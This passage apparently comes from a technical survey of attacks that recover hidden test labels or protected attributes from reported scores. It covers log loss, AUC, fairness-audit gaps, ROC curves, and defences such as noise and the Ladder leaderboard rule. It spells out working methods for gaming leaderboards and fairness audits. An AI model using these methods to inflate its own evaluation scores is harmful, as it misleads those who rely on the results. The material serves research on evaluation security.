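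An entrant who sees two different scores for the same submission needs fewer digits in each. Aggarwal and colleagues give an example that combines log loss with AUC, a score based on ranking. Three items receive probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The labels 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 1 both give a log loss of 0.55, but the AUC is undefined for the first list and 1 for the second. Together the two scores distinguish all eight possible lists. By their count, each score needs at least about 0.15 digits per label. They then state that double precision allows 90 labels per submission, but their count only sets an upper limit of about 100 and doesn't provide an encoding that reaches 90.

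### Does the attack survive any amount of noise?

If an organiser adds noise to the score, an entrant can allow for it by spreading the possible scores further apart. When the reported score is within τ of the true one, the entrant needs any two lists of labels to give true scores more than 2τ apart. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* achieves this by giving item i odds of 3^(2^i·N·τ). Switching the first label then moves the score by 2.2τ, the second by 4.4τ, the third by 8.8τ, and so on. Because the steps double, any two lists of labels give scores at least 2.2τ apart.

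In the paper, the attacker finds the right list of labels by comparing the score with all 2^N possibilities. With log loss, this search is unnecessary because each step is twice the one before. The attacker can divide the label-dependent part of the score by the smallest step and round to the nearest whole number, whose binary digits are the labels.

The main obstacle is that the attack needs extremely small probabilities. With noise of up to 0.01, the smallest probability in the submission is about 10⁻⁴⁹ for ten labels and about 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ for twenty. The researchers prove that any attack using a single noisy score needs numbers of this kind. In their experiments, they recovered up to 12 labels from one score with noise of 0.01, 8 with noise of 0.1 and 6 with noise of 1. Twelve labels is about the limit for double precision at noise of 0.01, because a thirteenth would need 10⁻⁵⁰⁸ and the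 smallest normal double-precision number is near 10⁻³⁰⁸.

*Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to a large family of losses. For binary labels, each of these losses equals an amount that depends only on the submission plus a separate amount for each item labelled 1. An entrant who can choose these separate amounts so that every subset has a different sum can recover all the labels. According to the abstract, such attacks succeed "even for arbitrary noise levels and using only a single query".

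Pure log loss has no upper limit, so however much noise the organiser adds, the entrant can produce larger score differences by choosing probabilities closer to zero. A minimum probability limits these differences. If it is 10⁻¹⁵ and the test has 1,000 items, switching one label changes the average loss by at most 34.5/1,000, or 0.035. Noise of up to 0.02 in either direction can hide that difference. Two lists that differ in one label can then always produce the same reported score, so no number of submissions is guaranteed to recover every label. With a minimum of 0.01, noise of up to 0.0023 in either direction is enough for the same test.

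Aggarwal and colleagues prove a similar limit in their appendix. If the loss never exceeds β and increases with every additional label of 1, the smallest gap between the losses of two labellings of N items is at most β/N. Squared error, another common score for probabilities, is bounded in this way, and they construct an attack on it only for scores without noise. They also show that if entrants can submit only 0s and 1s, a single score cannot identify the labels, because every submission with exactly one mistake gets the same score. The claim about arbitrary noise therefore holds only for unbounded losses, with unlimited digits and no minimum probability.

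The noise limit has two gaps. First, it assumes that the noise can always take the value least helpful to the entrant. If the organiser instead draws fresh random noise for every score, an entrant can submit the same file many times and average out the noise. Second, the limit only rules out certainty about every label, so an entrant may still learn most of them. Preventing that requires noise with a formal privacy guarantee, which the researchers recommend.

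They also suggest randomly flipping some test labels before scoring, so that any label an entrant recovers might be false, or scoring a random subset of unknown size. A fixed subset gives little protection, as Whitehill's result of 93.6% with five decimals shows.

The 2021 paper also shows that, for an arbitrary loss function, deciding whether any submission can separate all the labellings is co-NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. This offers little protection, because an attacker can use the public formulas for the common losses instead of a general method.

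### Hiding the attack in a model

Some organisers ask for a model instead of a list of predictions. Aggarwal and colleagues argue that the attack still works, because an attacker can replace the final layers of any neural network with a small two-layer "mutator" that ignores the input and outputs probabilities the attacker has chosen. The first layer has only negative weights, so it turns any input with positive values into zeros. The second layer adds fixed numbers and converts them into the chosen probabilities.

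Their proof covers the label of one input at a time, not a loss averaged over many inputs. A network that gives every input the same probabilities produces an average loss that depends only on how many inputs belong to each class. To recover individual labels, the attacker needs a model that gives each test input its own probabilities, and must know which input received which. This is easy if the test inputs are public, because the model can contain a lookup table, but the published construction is not enough if they are secret.

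### AUC and what can be learned from a ranking

AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks items with binary labels. It is the fraction of pairs of one positive and one negative item in which the model gives the positive item the higher value. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUC depends only on the order of these values, so an entrant can't use extreme probabilities to give each item its own weight.

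A single AUC score can reveal labels. Whitehill (2015), in *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests*, gives an example with four items, ranked from lowest to highest. If the AUC is 0.75, there must be four positive-negative pairs, because three pairs can't give that fraction. The test therefore has two positives and two negatives, and exactly one pair is in the wrong order. Only the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 fit. An AUC of 1 would reveal less, because three different lists of labels fit it.

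Whitehill's first attack on larger tests works for an entrant who already has a very good model and knows how many items are positive. With 45 negatives, 55 positives and an AUC of 0.985, about 37 of the 2,475 positive-negative pairs are in the wrong order. If one of the seven lowest-ranked items were positive, it would rank below at least 38 negatives, which is too many errors. All seven must therefore be negative. By the same reasoning, the 17 highest-ranked items must be positive, so the entrant knows 24 of the 100 labels for certain. The model was already most confident about these items, so the immediate benefit is small. But the entrant could train on them, and several entrants with different rankings could pool the labels they know.

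A second attack uses the score to improve all the predictions slightly. The entrant lists every set of labels that would give the reported AUC, weights each set by its probability under the model, and recalculates the probability of each label. In simulations with 16 items, this produced a small average gain, which was largest when the original AUC was near 0.5. Small gains can matter, since the top two teams in the 2015 KDD Cup, a data-mining competition, were 0.0003 apart.

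Sixteen items have 65,536 possible sets of labels, few enough for a computer to check them all. Whitehill proved that the number of sets that fit a given AUC grows exponentially with the number of items, so this approach soon becomes impractical. For an AUC of c = p/q and a test of n = 4q items, at least (2 − 2|c − 0.5|)^(n/4) sets fit. With an AUC of 0.75 and 1,008 items, this is more than 10⁴⁴. Whitehill notes that approximate methods might still work.

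The guarantee is also weak for very good models. With an AUC of 0.985, the smallest test the theorem covers has 800 items, and the theorem guarantees only about 370 compatible sets for it. *How Does Knowledge of the AUC Constrain the Set of Possible Ground-truth* (2017) points out that the theorem does not cover smaller tests or sizes between multiples of 4q. The paper gives a method for counting the compatible sets exactly and finds that their number can fall as a test grows, up to a certain size.

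The method starts from a perfect ranking, with every negative below every positive. Moving a positive down past one negative adds one wrong pair, so the method counts the ways to divide the wrong pairs among the positives. In the example with 45 negatives and 55 positives, there are 21,637 ways to get exactly 37 wrong pairs, compared with about 6 × 10²⁸ ways to arrange the labels without the score. A computer can list 21,637 possibilities almost instantly, so the attack that Whitehill found intractable in general can be easy for an entrant with a very good model.

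These limits apply to a single score. An entrant who can submit repeatedly can place one item at the bottom of the ranking, submit, then move it to the top and submit again. The AUC rises by one divided by the number of positives if the item is positive, and falls by one divided by the number of negatives if it is negative. On a balanced test of 1,000 items, the change is 0.002, which is visible in a score reported to three decimals. Repeating this for each item recovers every label in two submissions per item, the same number that Aggarwal and colleagues report for a later attack by Whitehill.

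## Fairness queries that reveal protected attributes

A hidden test set can contain secrets besides the correct answers, such as the race or gender of the people in it. The law often forbids lenders to ask credit applicants about race, yet they must still prove that their decisions don't discriminate. Leaving a protected attribute like race out of the model isn't enough, because other data can stand in for it. Apple's credit card, for instance, faced accusations of giving women lower limits than equally qualified men, although its model did not use gender.

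*Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* (Hamman, Chen and Dutta, 2022) describes a common way for institutions to restrict access to protected attributes. A compliance team holds the whole dataset, including the protected attributes, while the developers see only the remaining fields. The developers send each candidate model to the compliance team, which runs it on a test set and returns one number, the difference in how the model treats two groups. The developers can use these numbers to choose which model to deploy.

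This is the published attack closest to a developer exploiting repeated audits. The developer submits whole models, someone else holds the secret data, and checking many variants for bias looks like diligence. Hamman and colleagues note that the attack also works if an outside auditor replaces the compliance team. They demonstrated it on public datasets and do not report that any company's developers have used it.

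### Finding one person's group

The usual measure is the statistical parity gap, the average prediction in the advantaged group minus the average prediction in the disadvantaged group:

SP = (1/N₁) × (sum of predictions in the advantaged group) − (1/N₀) × (sum of predictions in the disadvantaged group).

N₁ and N₀ are the sizes of the two groups. If the model only accepts or rejects people, SP is the difference between the two groups' acceptance rates. Suppose a test set contains 100 applicants, 90 from an advantaged majority and 10 from a disadvantaged minority. A model that accepts 45 majority applicants and 3 minority applicants has an SP of 45/90 − 3/10 = 0.2.

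A developer who wants to know one applicant's group can submit a model that accepts that applicant and rejects everyone else. The gap is 1/90, or 0.011, if the applicant belongs to the majority, and −1/10 if the applicant belongs to the minority. The sign reveals the group, and the reciprocal of the gap's absolute value is that group's size, N₁ or N₀. Since the developer knows there are 100 applicants, subtraction gives the other group's size.

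A compliance team would probably question a model that accepts only one person. Hamman and colleagues therefore use two ordinary models that differ in a single prediction. Suppose the first is the model with a gap of 0.2, and the second also accepts one applicant whom the first rejected. The gap rises to 46/90 − 3/10 = 0.211 if that applicant belongs to the majority, and falls to 45/90 − 4/10 = 0.1 if they belong to the minority. The two models agree on 99 of 100 people, so their accuracy is almost the same.

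The same subtraction reveals a test label, but every item has the same weight in an accuracy score, while a person's weight in the gap depends on the size of their group. If the compliance team rounds to one decimal, the gap stays at 0.2 for a majority applicant and drops to 0.1 for a minority applicant. Rounding therefore protects members of the smaller group less.

### Solving for everyone

To find everyone's group, the developer treats each returned gap as an equation. Give person j an unknown value v_j, which is 1/N₁ for a member of the advantaged group and −1/N₀ for a member of the disadvantaged group. If model i gives person j the prediction h_i(x_j), its gap is

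SP_i = h_i(x₁)v₁ + h_i(x₂)v₂ + … + h_i(x_n)v_n.

The developer knows the predictions and the gap, so only the v's are unknown. With n people, n equations have exactly one solution as long as none follows from the others. The developer can train one good model and make n variants, each with a different person's prediction reversed. In fact, n − 1 queries are enough, because the group sizes determine the last person's v. For 100 applicants this takes about 100 queries, all for models of nearly equal accuracy.

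Hamman and colleagues reduce the number of queries with compressed sensing, a technique for recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when nearly all the numbers are zero. The v's are never zero, so the developer can rewrite each one as 1/N₁ − s_j, where s_j is 0 for a majority member and 1/N₁ + 1/N₀ (0.111 in the example) for a minority member. The developer can then calculate the 1/N₁ part of every answer and subtract it, which leaves equations for the s_j values, 90 of which are zero and 10 of which are equal to one another.

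With fewer equations than people, many lists fit. The developer picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which a standard linear program can find quickly. This is usually the list with the fewest non-zero entries, and it is the true one if the measurements roughly preserve the length of every list that is mostly zeros. Random measurements do so with high probability once their number reaches the order of

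N₀ log(n/N₀).

The minority's size limits the number of possible answers. There are about 10³⁰ ways to divide 100 people into two groups, but only about 1.7 × 10¹³ ways to choose a minority of 10.

Hamman and colleagues take a trained model that outputs probabilities and add a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to each person's output. Each variant uses new random amounts. Random accept-or-reject decisions would also serve as measurements, but no one would believe that the developer wanted to deploy such models.

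### The experiments on the Adult dataset

They tested this on Adult, a public dataset of 48,842 people used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Race was the hidden attribute. They kept only White and Black people, 10.4% of whom were Black, and drew test sets of 100 and 1,000 people.

Leakage, the measure of the attack's success, is the share of each group that the attacker classifies correctly, averaged across the groups. Guessing that everyone is White would be right for about 90% of people but would score only 50%.

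| People in the test set | Queries | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 63% |
| 100 | 40 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 100% |

The 40 models had an average accuracy of 86.23%, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point, so their performance would not have looked odd. For both test set sizes, full recovery took about 1.7 times N₀ ln(n/N₀) queries. The attack requires more queries when the minority is larger. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 310 women and 690 men, recovering everyone's gender took about 800 queries.

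A developer could manage with far fewer, because compressed sensing ignores the fact that all the non-zero values are equal. Suppose the compliance team reports five decimals. The developer asks for the gap of the base model, then for that of a variant with one changed prediction, which gives the group sizes. Next, the developer raises the outputs for ten people by 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, halving each time. Every subset of the ten has a different sum, so the change in the gap shows which of them belong to the minority. Ten such batches cover all 100 people, for a total of 12 queries instead of 40. (This follows from the formula and is not one of the published experiments.)

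Less informative measures still leak protected attributes. If the compliance team reports only the absolute value of the gap, the developer can still sort people into two groups, and the group sizes usually show which is the minority. Another common measure, the equal opportunity gap, compares only people whose correct label is positive, such as borrowers who repaid, so it reveals only their attributes.

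*SoK* (2026), a survey of reconstruction attacks, describes the general result behind these leaks. Dinur and Nissim showed that someone can reconstruct nearly all of a dataset if they get accurate enough answers to enough counting questions. Asking for the statistical parity gap is a counting question because the gap gives the number of minority members among the people a model accepts.

### Fitting the noise to the dataset

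As a defence, Hamman and colleagues add random noise that gives each person's attribute differential privacy, where a smaller ε means stronger protection. The amount of noise depends on how much one person's attribute can change the answers.

The ordinary method adds Laplace noise scaled to the worst possible dataset, in which the minority has two members and one of them changes group. That change can move a gap by 1/2 + 1/(n−1). In the example with a minority of ten, one change can move the gap by only 1/10 + 1/91, or 0.11, so the Laplace noise seems several times larger than necessary for this dataset.

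The compliance team cannot simply use the smaller figure, because the amount of noise would then give away the size of the minority. Hamman and colleagues use a compromise called smooth sensitivity, which considers every possible dataset but gives less weight to those that differ from the real one in many people's attributes. For m queries, they draw noise from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, and multiply it by

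(6/ε) × max[ m/(N₁+1) + m/N₀ , e^(−ε(N₀−2)/(6m)) × (m/(n−1) + m/2) ].

The first expression in the brackets describes the real dataset. The second describes the worst dataset, discounted for its distance from the real one.

They report these results for Adult:

| People and queries | ε | Average error, fitted noise | Average error, Laplace | Leakage, fitted noise | Leakage, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
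| 100 people, 40 queries | 10 | 0.0123 | 0.2368 | 49% | 43% |
| 100 people, 40 queries | 100 | 0.0007 | 0.0276 | 67% | 47% |
| 1,000 people, 400 queries | 10 | 0.0422 | 0.2163 | 52% | 52% |
| 1,000 people, 400 queries | 100 | 0.0002 | 0.0544 | 55% | 49% |

On these figures, the fitted noise is much more accurate than Laplace noise. It also leaks more in the second row (67% versus 47%), although Hamman and colleagues describe the leakage as similar.

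The reported errors are a bigger problem because they don't match the formula. For 100 people, 40 queries and ε = 100, with a minority of ten, the multiplier is 6 × 4.44/100, or 0.27. Half of all Cauchy draws exceed their multiplier in magnitude, so half the answers should be wrong by more than 0.27, nearly 400 times the reported average. Laplace noise should give an average error of 0.20, also well above the reported figure. According to the theorem, the fitted noise is worse than Laplace noise in this experiment.

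An error of 0.0007 would also be too small to protect anyone. Changing one applicant's prediction from rejection to acceptance moves the gap up by 0.011 or down by 0.1, and a developer could easily detect either change despite the noise. The attack in the experiment recovered only 67% because it looks for a list that fits the noisy answers exactly. A developer who compared two near-identical models would recover more, so the 67% understates how much the defence leaks.

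### How weak is ε = 100?

Hamman and colleagues use ε = 100 in their main plots for Adult and ε = 1,000 in those for German Credit. With ε = 100, a set of answers may be up to e¹⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10⁴³) times as likely under one value of a person's attribute as under the other.

*A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (2022) illustrates values of ε with a survey in which people answer a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability e^ε/(1+e^ε) and lie otherwise. With ε = 1 they tell the truth 73% of the time, and with ε = 10 they lie about once in 22,000 answers. With ε = 100, nobody would ever lie in practice. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, calls the guarantee strong up to ε = 1 and reasonable up to 10. Above 10, it recommends other evidence that the data are safe, such as tests against real attacks.

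*Probing the Transition to Dataset-Level Privacy in ML Models* (2023) points out that very large values of ε sometimes protect people much better in practice than the formal bound suggests. The 55% leakage in the last row of the table may not be an example of this, because it too comes from an attack that makes no allowance for noise. In simulations with 1,000 people and ε = 100, the same attack reached 56% when the minority had 100 members and 71% when it had 10. The smallest groups, which fairness rules often exist to protect, were again the most exposed.

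The fitted noise can be useful under a strict guarantee if the developer asks very few questions. With 1,000 people, a minority of 104 and ε = 1, the formula gives a multiplier of 0.064 for a single query, compared with 0.50 for Laplace noise. The fitted noise is then small enough that a compliance team could still detect a large gap. If five queries share the same ε, the multiplier for each rises to 0.50, and at 40 queries it is 79, on a measure that only runs from −1 to 1. The defence can support an occasional fairness check, but not the hundreds of comparisons developers might want while tuning a model.

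### What the developer has to know

The attack requires knowledge that developers would normally lack in a confidential audit. Hamman and colleagues assume that the developers and the compliance team use the same test set, and that the developers can see everything in it except the protected attribute. The developers can therefore choose a prediction for each person and know every coefficient in their equations. If the compliance team tested the model on people unknown to the developers, the developers would still receive gaps, but they could not write down the equations or connect a solution to anyone. Hamman and colleagues mention the possibility of a separate test set but warn that it may not represent the training population well.

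The recovered protected attributes also differ from test answers, but a developer could likewise use them to inflate a score, in this case on a fairness test. In the example with a gap of 0.2, a developer who knows everyone's group can change the model to accept two more of the ten minority applicants. Both acceptance rates are then 50% and the gap is zero. If the change affects only those two people, the model treats everyone outside the test set as before. This use is an inference from the published attack, which only recovers the attributes.

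### ROC curves

A published ROC curve can reveal more than a single number such as AUC, the area under the curve. The curve shows how well a model separates positive from negative cases as the threshold for calling a case positive falls. The vertical axis gives the share of actual positives that score above the threshold, and the horizontal axis gives the share of actual negatives that do.

As the threshold falls past each case, an exact ROC curve moves up if the case is positive and right if it is negative. For example, the sequence up, up, right, up, right gives the labels 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, from the highest-ranked case to the lowest. Anyone who knows how the model ranked the test cases can therefore read every label from one exact curve, if no two cases are tied.

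Matthews and Harel (2013) studied a related risk for medical research in *An examination of data confidentiality and disclosure issues*. They simulated a diagnostic test and used its ROC curve, along with the other patients' records, to reconstruct the missing patients' data. They recovered each missing patient's disease status exactly, as well as the rank order of the test results.

*Differentially Private Algorithms for Empirical Machine Learning* (Stoddard, Chen and Machanavajjhala, 2014) presents a private version of the ROC curve. Adding separate Laplace noise at each threshold distorts the curve badly, because every additional threshold increases the noise needed at all of them. The method first uses noisy medians to pick thresholds that divide the cases into groups of roughly equal size. It then adds noise in a way that suits running totals, and finally adjusts the results so that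 the curve never decreases.

On a test set of 558 text messages with ε = 1, the median area between the private and true curves was 0.023, compared with 0.218 for plain Laplace noise. With ε = 0.1, the figures were 0.092 and 0.442. Both values of ε give far stricter guarantees than ε = 100. The curves can still separate a good classifier from a poor one, though not two classifiers whose AUCs differ by 0.01. Each guarantee covers only one curve, so if the organiser publishes a second curve on the same data, the two values of ε add up.

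*DPAUC* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2022) adapts the idea to test data spread over many devices. Each device adds noise to its own counts before sending them to a central server.

The 2014 paper also contained a faulty privacy proof, for a separate method of choosing which inputs a model should use. That method compares any number of statistics with one noisy threshold and reports only whether each is above or below it. *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique* (Chen and Machanavajjhala, 2015) proved that methods of this kind do not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε, and used one to recover small counts exactly with high accuracy. Both researchers were among the method's inventors, who had believed that the privacy loss did not grow with the number of comparisons. An auditor would make the same mistake by answering only "pass" or "fail" and using the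 same secretly shifted pass mark every time. The ROC method does not depend on the faulty proof.

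## The Ladder: publishing a score only when it improves

The attacks described so far work best when the organiser returns a score for every submission. The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's leaderboard rule, shows a team a new score only when a submission beats the team's previous best by a set margin, the step η.

### The rule

Blum and Hardt write the rule in terms of error rates. For accuracy, it works like this:

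1. Start with no published score.
2. Measure the accuracy of each new submission on the hidden test set.
3. If it exceeds the last published score by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it. The first submission always counts as an improvement.
4. Otherwise, show the last published score again.

Here is an invented series of six submissions with a step of 0.01:

| Submission | Measured accuracy | Accuracy to beat | Published score |
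|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.742 | none | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.748 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.757 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.731 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.768 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 6 | 0.774 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The team's fourth submission is much worse than its third, and its fifth is better, but both get the same response. Changing one answer on a 1,000-item test moves the accuracy by only 0.001, so it usually has no visible effect.

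### Leaderboard error

The Ladder says almost nothing about the accuracy of a submission that fails to improve, so Blum and Hardt judge it by a weaker standard than the accuracy of every score. If A(f_i) is the true accuracy of submission i and R_t is the score on display after submission t, the leaderboard error over k submissions is

max over t ≤ k of | max over i ≤ t of A(f_i) − R_t |.

A small leaderboard error means the displayed score was always close to the true accuracy of the team's best model so far, which is enough to rank the teams.

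Estimating every submission's accuracy is much harder than estimating only the best score so far, as Blum and Hardt do. Under a standard assumption about computational hardness, no efficient method can reliably estimate the accuracy of more than about n² adaptively chosen models, where n is the number of test items. With 4,000 items, that limit is about 16 million submissions. Competitions have trouble long before then because the error of ordinary scoring grows as √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions.

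### Counting the possible histories

The proof relies on a limit to how many times the published score can change. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1 and each update raises the score by at least η, so the score can change only about 1/η times, however many submissions a team makes.

Suppose the team has a fixed strategy for choosing its next submission from the scores so far. Its possible submissions then form a tree that branches wherever the organiser could give different answers. To identify one submission in this tree, it is enough to give its position in the sequence and list the earlier updates, with the time and new score of each. All other answers were repeats. Blum and Hardt show that for t submissions this description takes at most

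B = (1/η + 2) × log₂(4t/η) bits.

For a step of 0.1 and 1,000 submissions, B is 12 × log₂(40,000), or about 183 bits. The strategy can therefore lead to at most 2¹⁸³ different submissions, out of 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ possible arrangements of 4,000 binary labels. If the labels are random, the chance of recovering them all is at most 1 in 2³⁸¹⁷. On an ordinary leaderboard, 1,000 exact scores can carry almost 12,000 bits. Even 183 bits is an overestimate, because the published score can only rise through eleven values. Counting the possible histories directly gives about 84 bits.

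The tree contains the team's response to every possible history, so none of its submissions depends on the hidden labels. The standard bound for models chosen in advance therefore applies to all of them at once, with 2¹⁸³ in place of the number of submissions. With 4,000 test items, there is at least a 95% chance that every measured accuracy is within 12.8 percentage points of the true one. Rounding and withheld improvements can add at most one step, or 10 points, to the error, for a total error of at most about 23 points.

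This guarantee is weak for a test of this size. It rules out the 50-point inflation that full label recovery would achieve, but the plain boosting attack gains only 11 points from 1,000 ordinary scores. The theorem becomes useful on much larger test sets. It also assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1, so an organiser who uses log loss must first cap and rescale it. With a minimum probability of 10⁻¹⁵, a step of 0.1 on the rescaled score equals 3.45 in log loss, which is more than the difference between a perfect three-class model and one that gives every class a probability of 1/3.

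### How close the Ladder comes to the best possible error

A smaller step makes the published scores more precise but allows more updates, so feedback can lead to more models. The error from these extra models is of order √(log(kn)/(ηn)), and the error from the step itself is η. The two are equal when η is of order

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3),

which is also the order of the Ladder's leaderboard error. The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, whereas the worst-case error of an ordinary leaderboard grows with √k. The cube root is costly, though. Halving the error takes eight times as much test data, compared with four times for models chosen in advance.

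Blum and Hardt also prove that no rule can achieve an error below order (log k/n)^(1/2), even if the team chooses all its models in advance. Their proof considers k models, one with an error rate slightly below one half and the rest with an error rate of exactly one half. A leaderboard with a small enough error would reveal the better model, but finding it among k candidates requires a minimum amount of data.

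*Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) narrowed the gap between the two bounds by adding random noise both to the comparison that decides whether a submission is an improvement and to each new published score. The loss of privacy then depends mainly on the number of updates, and a known theorem converts a limit on privacy loss into a limit on overfitting. The error is of order n^(−0.4), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a million test items and 1,000 submissions, the formulas give 2.7 percentage points for the original Ladder, 1.6 for the shaky version and 0.26 for the lower bound. These figures leave out constant factors, which are large in Hardt's proof.

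Hardt also proved that rules without enough noise cannot do this well. He calls a rule faithful if each new score it publishes is likely to be within 1/(2√n) of the measured one, and shows that a faithful rule cannot achieve error below order n^(−1/3). His proof uses a stronger version of the boosting attack. Random lists soon stop beating the best score on the Ladder, so the ordinary attack stops getting feedback. But an entrant who already knows the answers to some easy items can hold most of them back and add a few more to each submission, so that every new random list has a chance of beating the best score.

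Each record uses up at least one step, so the entrant gets about 1/η scores in total. When η is near n^(−1/3), a boosting attack with that many scores gains about n^(−1/3) as well. (Hardt counts the original Ladder as faithful, but a step of that size rounds scores more coarsely than the definition allows. The result fits the version without parameters better, because it rounds only to 1/n.)

In Hardt's simulations of the plain boosting attack, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n removed most of the inflation. With 4,000 labels, that standard deviation is 4.7 percentage points, enough to reverse the order of entries two points apart. Hardt conjectured that an error of order n^(−1/2) might be possible, but noted that any improvement on n^(−0.4) would also improve the best known results for estimating every submission's accuracy.

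### Letting a significance test set the margin

An organiser may not know which step size will suit a whole competition. Blum and Hardt therefore offer a parameter-free version, which compares each submission item by item with the team's previous best. It calculates s, the standard deviation of the difference in error across the items, and publishes a new score if the improvement exceeds s/√n, where n is the number of items.

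The margin is smaller when the two submissions are similar. On a test of 4,000 items, the new submission must improve by about 0.35 percentage points if the two differ in correctness on 5% of the items, and by about 0.87 points if they differ on 30%.

The comparison is a one-sided paired t-test at a significance level of roughly 0.15. Blum and Hardt call this use of the test heuristic because the team chose its model after seeing earlier scores, which violates the test's usual assumptions, and because the organiser runs the test many times without correcting for the repetition.

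An attacker can exploit the shrinking margin. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, starts with a submission that is half 0s and half 1s, then swaps one 0 with one 1 in each attempt. If both changes are correct, the accuracy rises by 2/n. The submissions differ in only two places, so the required margin is 1.4/n and the organiser publishes the new score. The attacker then knows both labels and can continue from the improved submission. Correcting a single answer would not work, because the gain of 1/n only equals the margin. With a fixed step of 0.01, neither gain would normally change the published score.

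Zheng also simplifies the original rule by removing the separate margin. The organiser publishes the team's best score so far, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. In the example above, the second submission would raise the published score to 0.75 and the fifth to 0.77. A new score still has to beat the last published one by about η/2, which limits the number of updates.

### The boosting attack and the Kaggle replay

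Blum and Hardt tested the parameter-free version in two experiments. The first used the boosting attack with 4,000 scored labels. They adapted the attack to the Ladder by voting only with the lists that set a new record, since the organiser's answers provide no useful information about the others.

New records quickly become rare as more random lists are submitted. Of 1,000 lists, only about seven beat every earlier one, even if the Ladder requires no minimum improvement, whereas the attack can use roughly 500 on an ordinary leaderboard. Averaged over five runs, the final score on the Ladder was no more inflated than expected from picking the best of k random lists. With 1,000 lists and 4,000 labels, the best list is expected to score about 52.6% by chance.

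The experiment did not test entrants who adapt further, such as by using Zheng's swaps or holding back known answers. It therefore shows that the Ladder stops this attack, but not that the parameter-free version is secure.

In their second experiment, Blum and Hardt tested how the rule would affect a real competition. Kaggle gave them the submissions from its Photo Quality Prediction contest, in which 200 teams competed on 12,000 test items. The public leaderboard used 3,600 of these items and the private one used the other 8,400. Blum and Hardt recomputed both leaderboards with the Ladder, using the 1,785 of 1,830 submissions that they could process.

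The rankings barely changed. In the private leaderboard's top ten, the sixth and eighth teams swapped places. On the public leaderboard, the fifth team dropped to seventh and the two teams below it moved up. These changes are too small to matter statistically. When Blum and Hardt used the private data to compare the public leader with each of the next nine submissions, only those ranked eighth and ninth differed significantly from it after a correction for multiple tests.

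This contest showed little overfitting to begin with, so the replay can't test how well the Ladder prevents it. It does show that the rule need not disturb an honest ranking. But the entrants made these submissions after receiving ordinary scores, so the replay can't show whether they would have built equally good models with less feedback.

### Several accounts

Blum and Hardt's guarantee covers one series of submissions. If an organiser runs a separate Ladder for each team, a team with two accounts gets two series of answers and can use both to plan its next submission. Zheng extended the proof to M accounts and found an error of order

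(M log k/n)^(1/3).

To keep the error below ε, the organiser needs on the order of M log k/ε³ test examples. Ten accounts therefore require ten times as much data as one. If the size of the test set is fixed, going from one account to ten roughly doubles the upper bound on the error.

In the extreme case, an entrant opens a new account for every submission. The Ladder scores each account's first submission, so it works like an ordinary leaderboard with rounded scores. In Zheng's simulation of a boosting attack with 1,000 labels, 1,000 submissions to an ordinary leaderboard raise the score from 50% to about 80%. Zheng points out that an entrant with 1,000 accounts could do the same on the Ladder. A step much larger than the random variation in score between lists would still weaken this attack.

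Even with a single account, Zheng estimates that the Ladder needs about a million test items to keep its error to 0.01. Zheng concludes that it may not be worth using, because the organiser could give entrants those items as training data instead. The estimate leaves out constants and logarithms. With them included, Zheng's inequality gives about 22 million items for 1,000 submissions and a 5% chance of failure. But the inequality is only an upper bound on the error, and Zheng knew of no attack that reached it, so the Ladder may do better in practice.

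Blum and Hardt suggest another arrangement that does not assume one account per entrant. The organiser keeps a separate Ladder for each rank and compares each new submission with them from the top down, so entrants cannot get a fresh start by opening a new account.

Showing exact ranks can leak labels even if the organiser hides every score. In another of Zheng's attacks, an entrant submits a random list of answers from one account, then changes one answer and submits the new list from a second account. The ranks show which list is better. The entrant then changes another answer in the better list and submits it from the lower-ranked account. If that account overtakes the other, the change was correct; otherwise, the entrant tries a different item. By repeating this, the entrant can reach a perfect score. To prevent this, the organiser has to let entries with nearly equal scores share a rank,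 which the Ladder's rounding does automatically.

### What honest entrants lose

A developer whose new idea improves accuracy by half a point gets no new score from a Ladder with a step of one point. The developer can't tell this idea from a harmful one and may abandon it. Several small improvements could together exceed the step, but only if the developer keeps them without knowing whether each one helps.

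*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) measured how much restricted feedback hinders AI agents that develop models. Instances of Claude Opus repeatedly edited training code and submitted the resulting models for evaluation on a hidden validation set. Some agents received the full numerical score, while others received only one bit indicating whether the model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, which ranged from census records to image and language tasks, the agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed those with full scores on separate holdout data.

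This rule has no minimum step. Bertran and colleagues instead limit each run to 50 submissions and seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 submissions in about 14 million ways, and identifying one of them takes about 24 bits. With 5,000 validation examples, the measured accuracy is within 2.4 percentage points of the true accuracy at the first improvement and within 4.7 at the seventh, with 95% confidence that all seven limits hold at once. A sharper calculation for accurate models cuts these limits by up to half. On the five classification datasets, validation and holdout accuracy differed by at most 1.9 points.

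The agents seem to have needed little detail because they were choosing between quite different training methods, whose effects were large enough to show up in a single bit. Entrants near the end of a competition are often trying to gain fractions of a point, so they might lose more from the lack of detail.

### How much the margin matters

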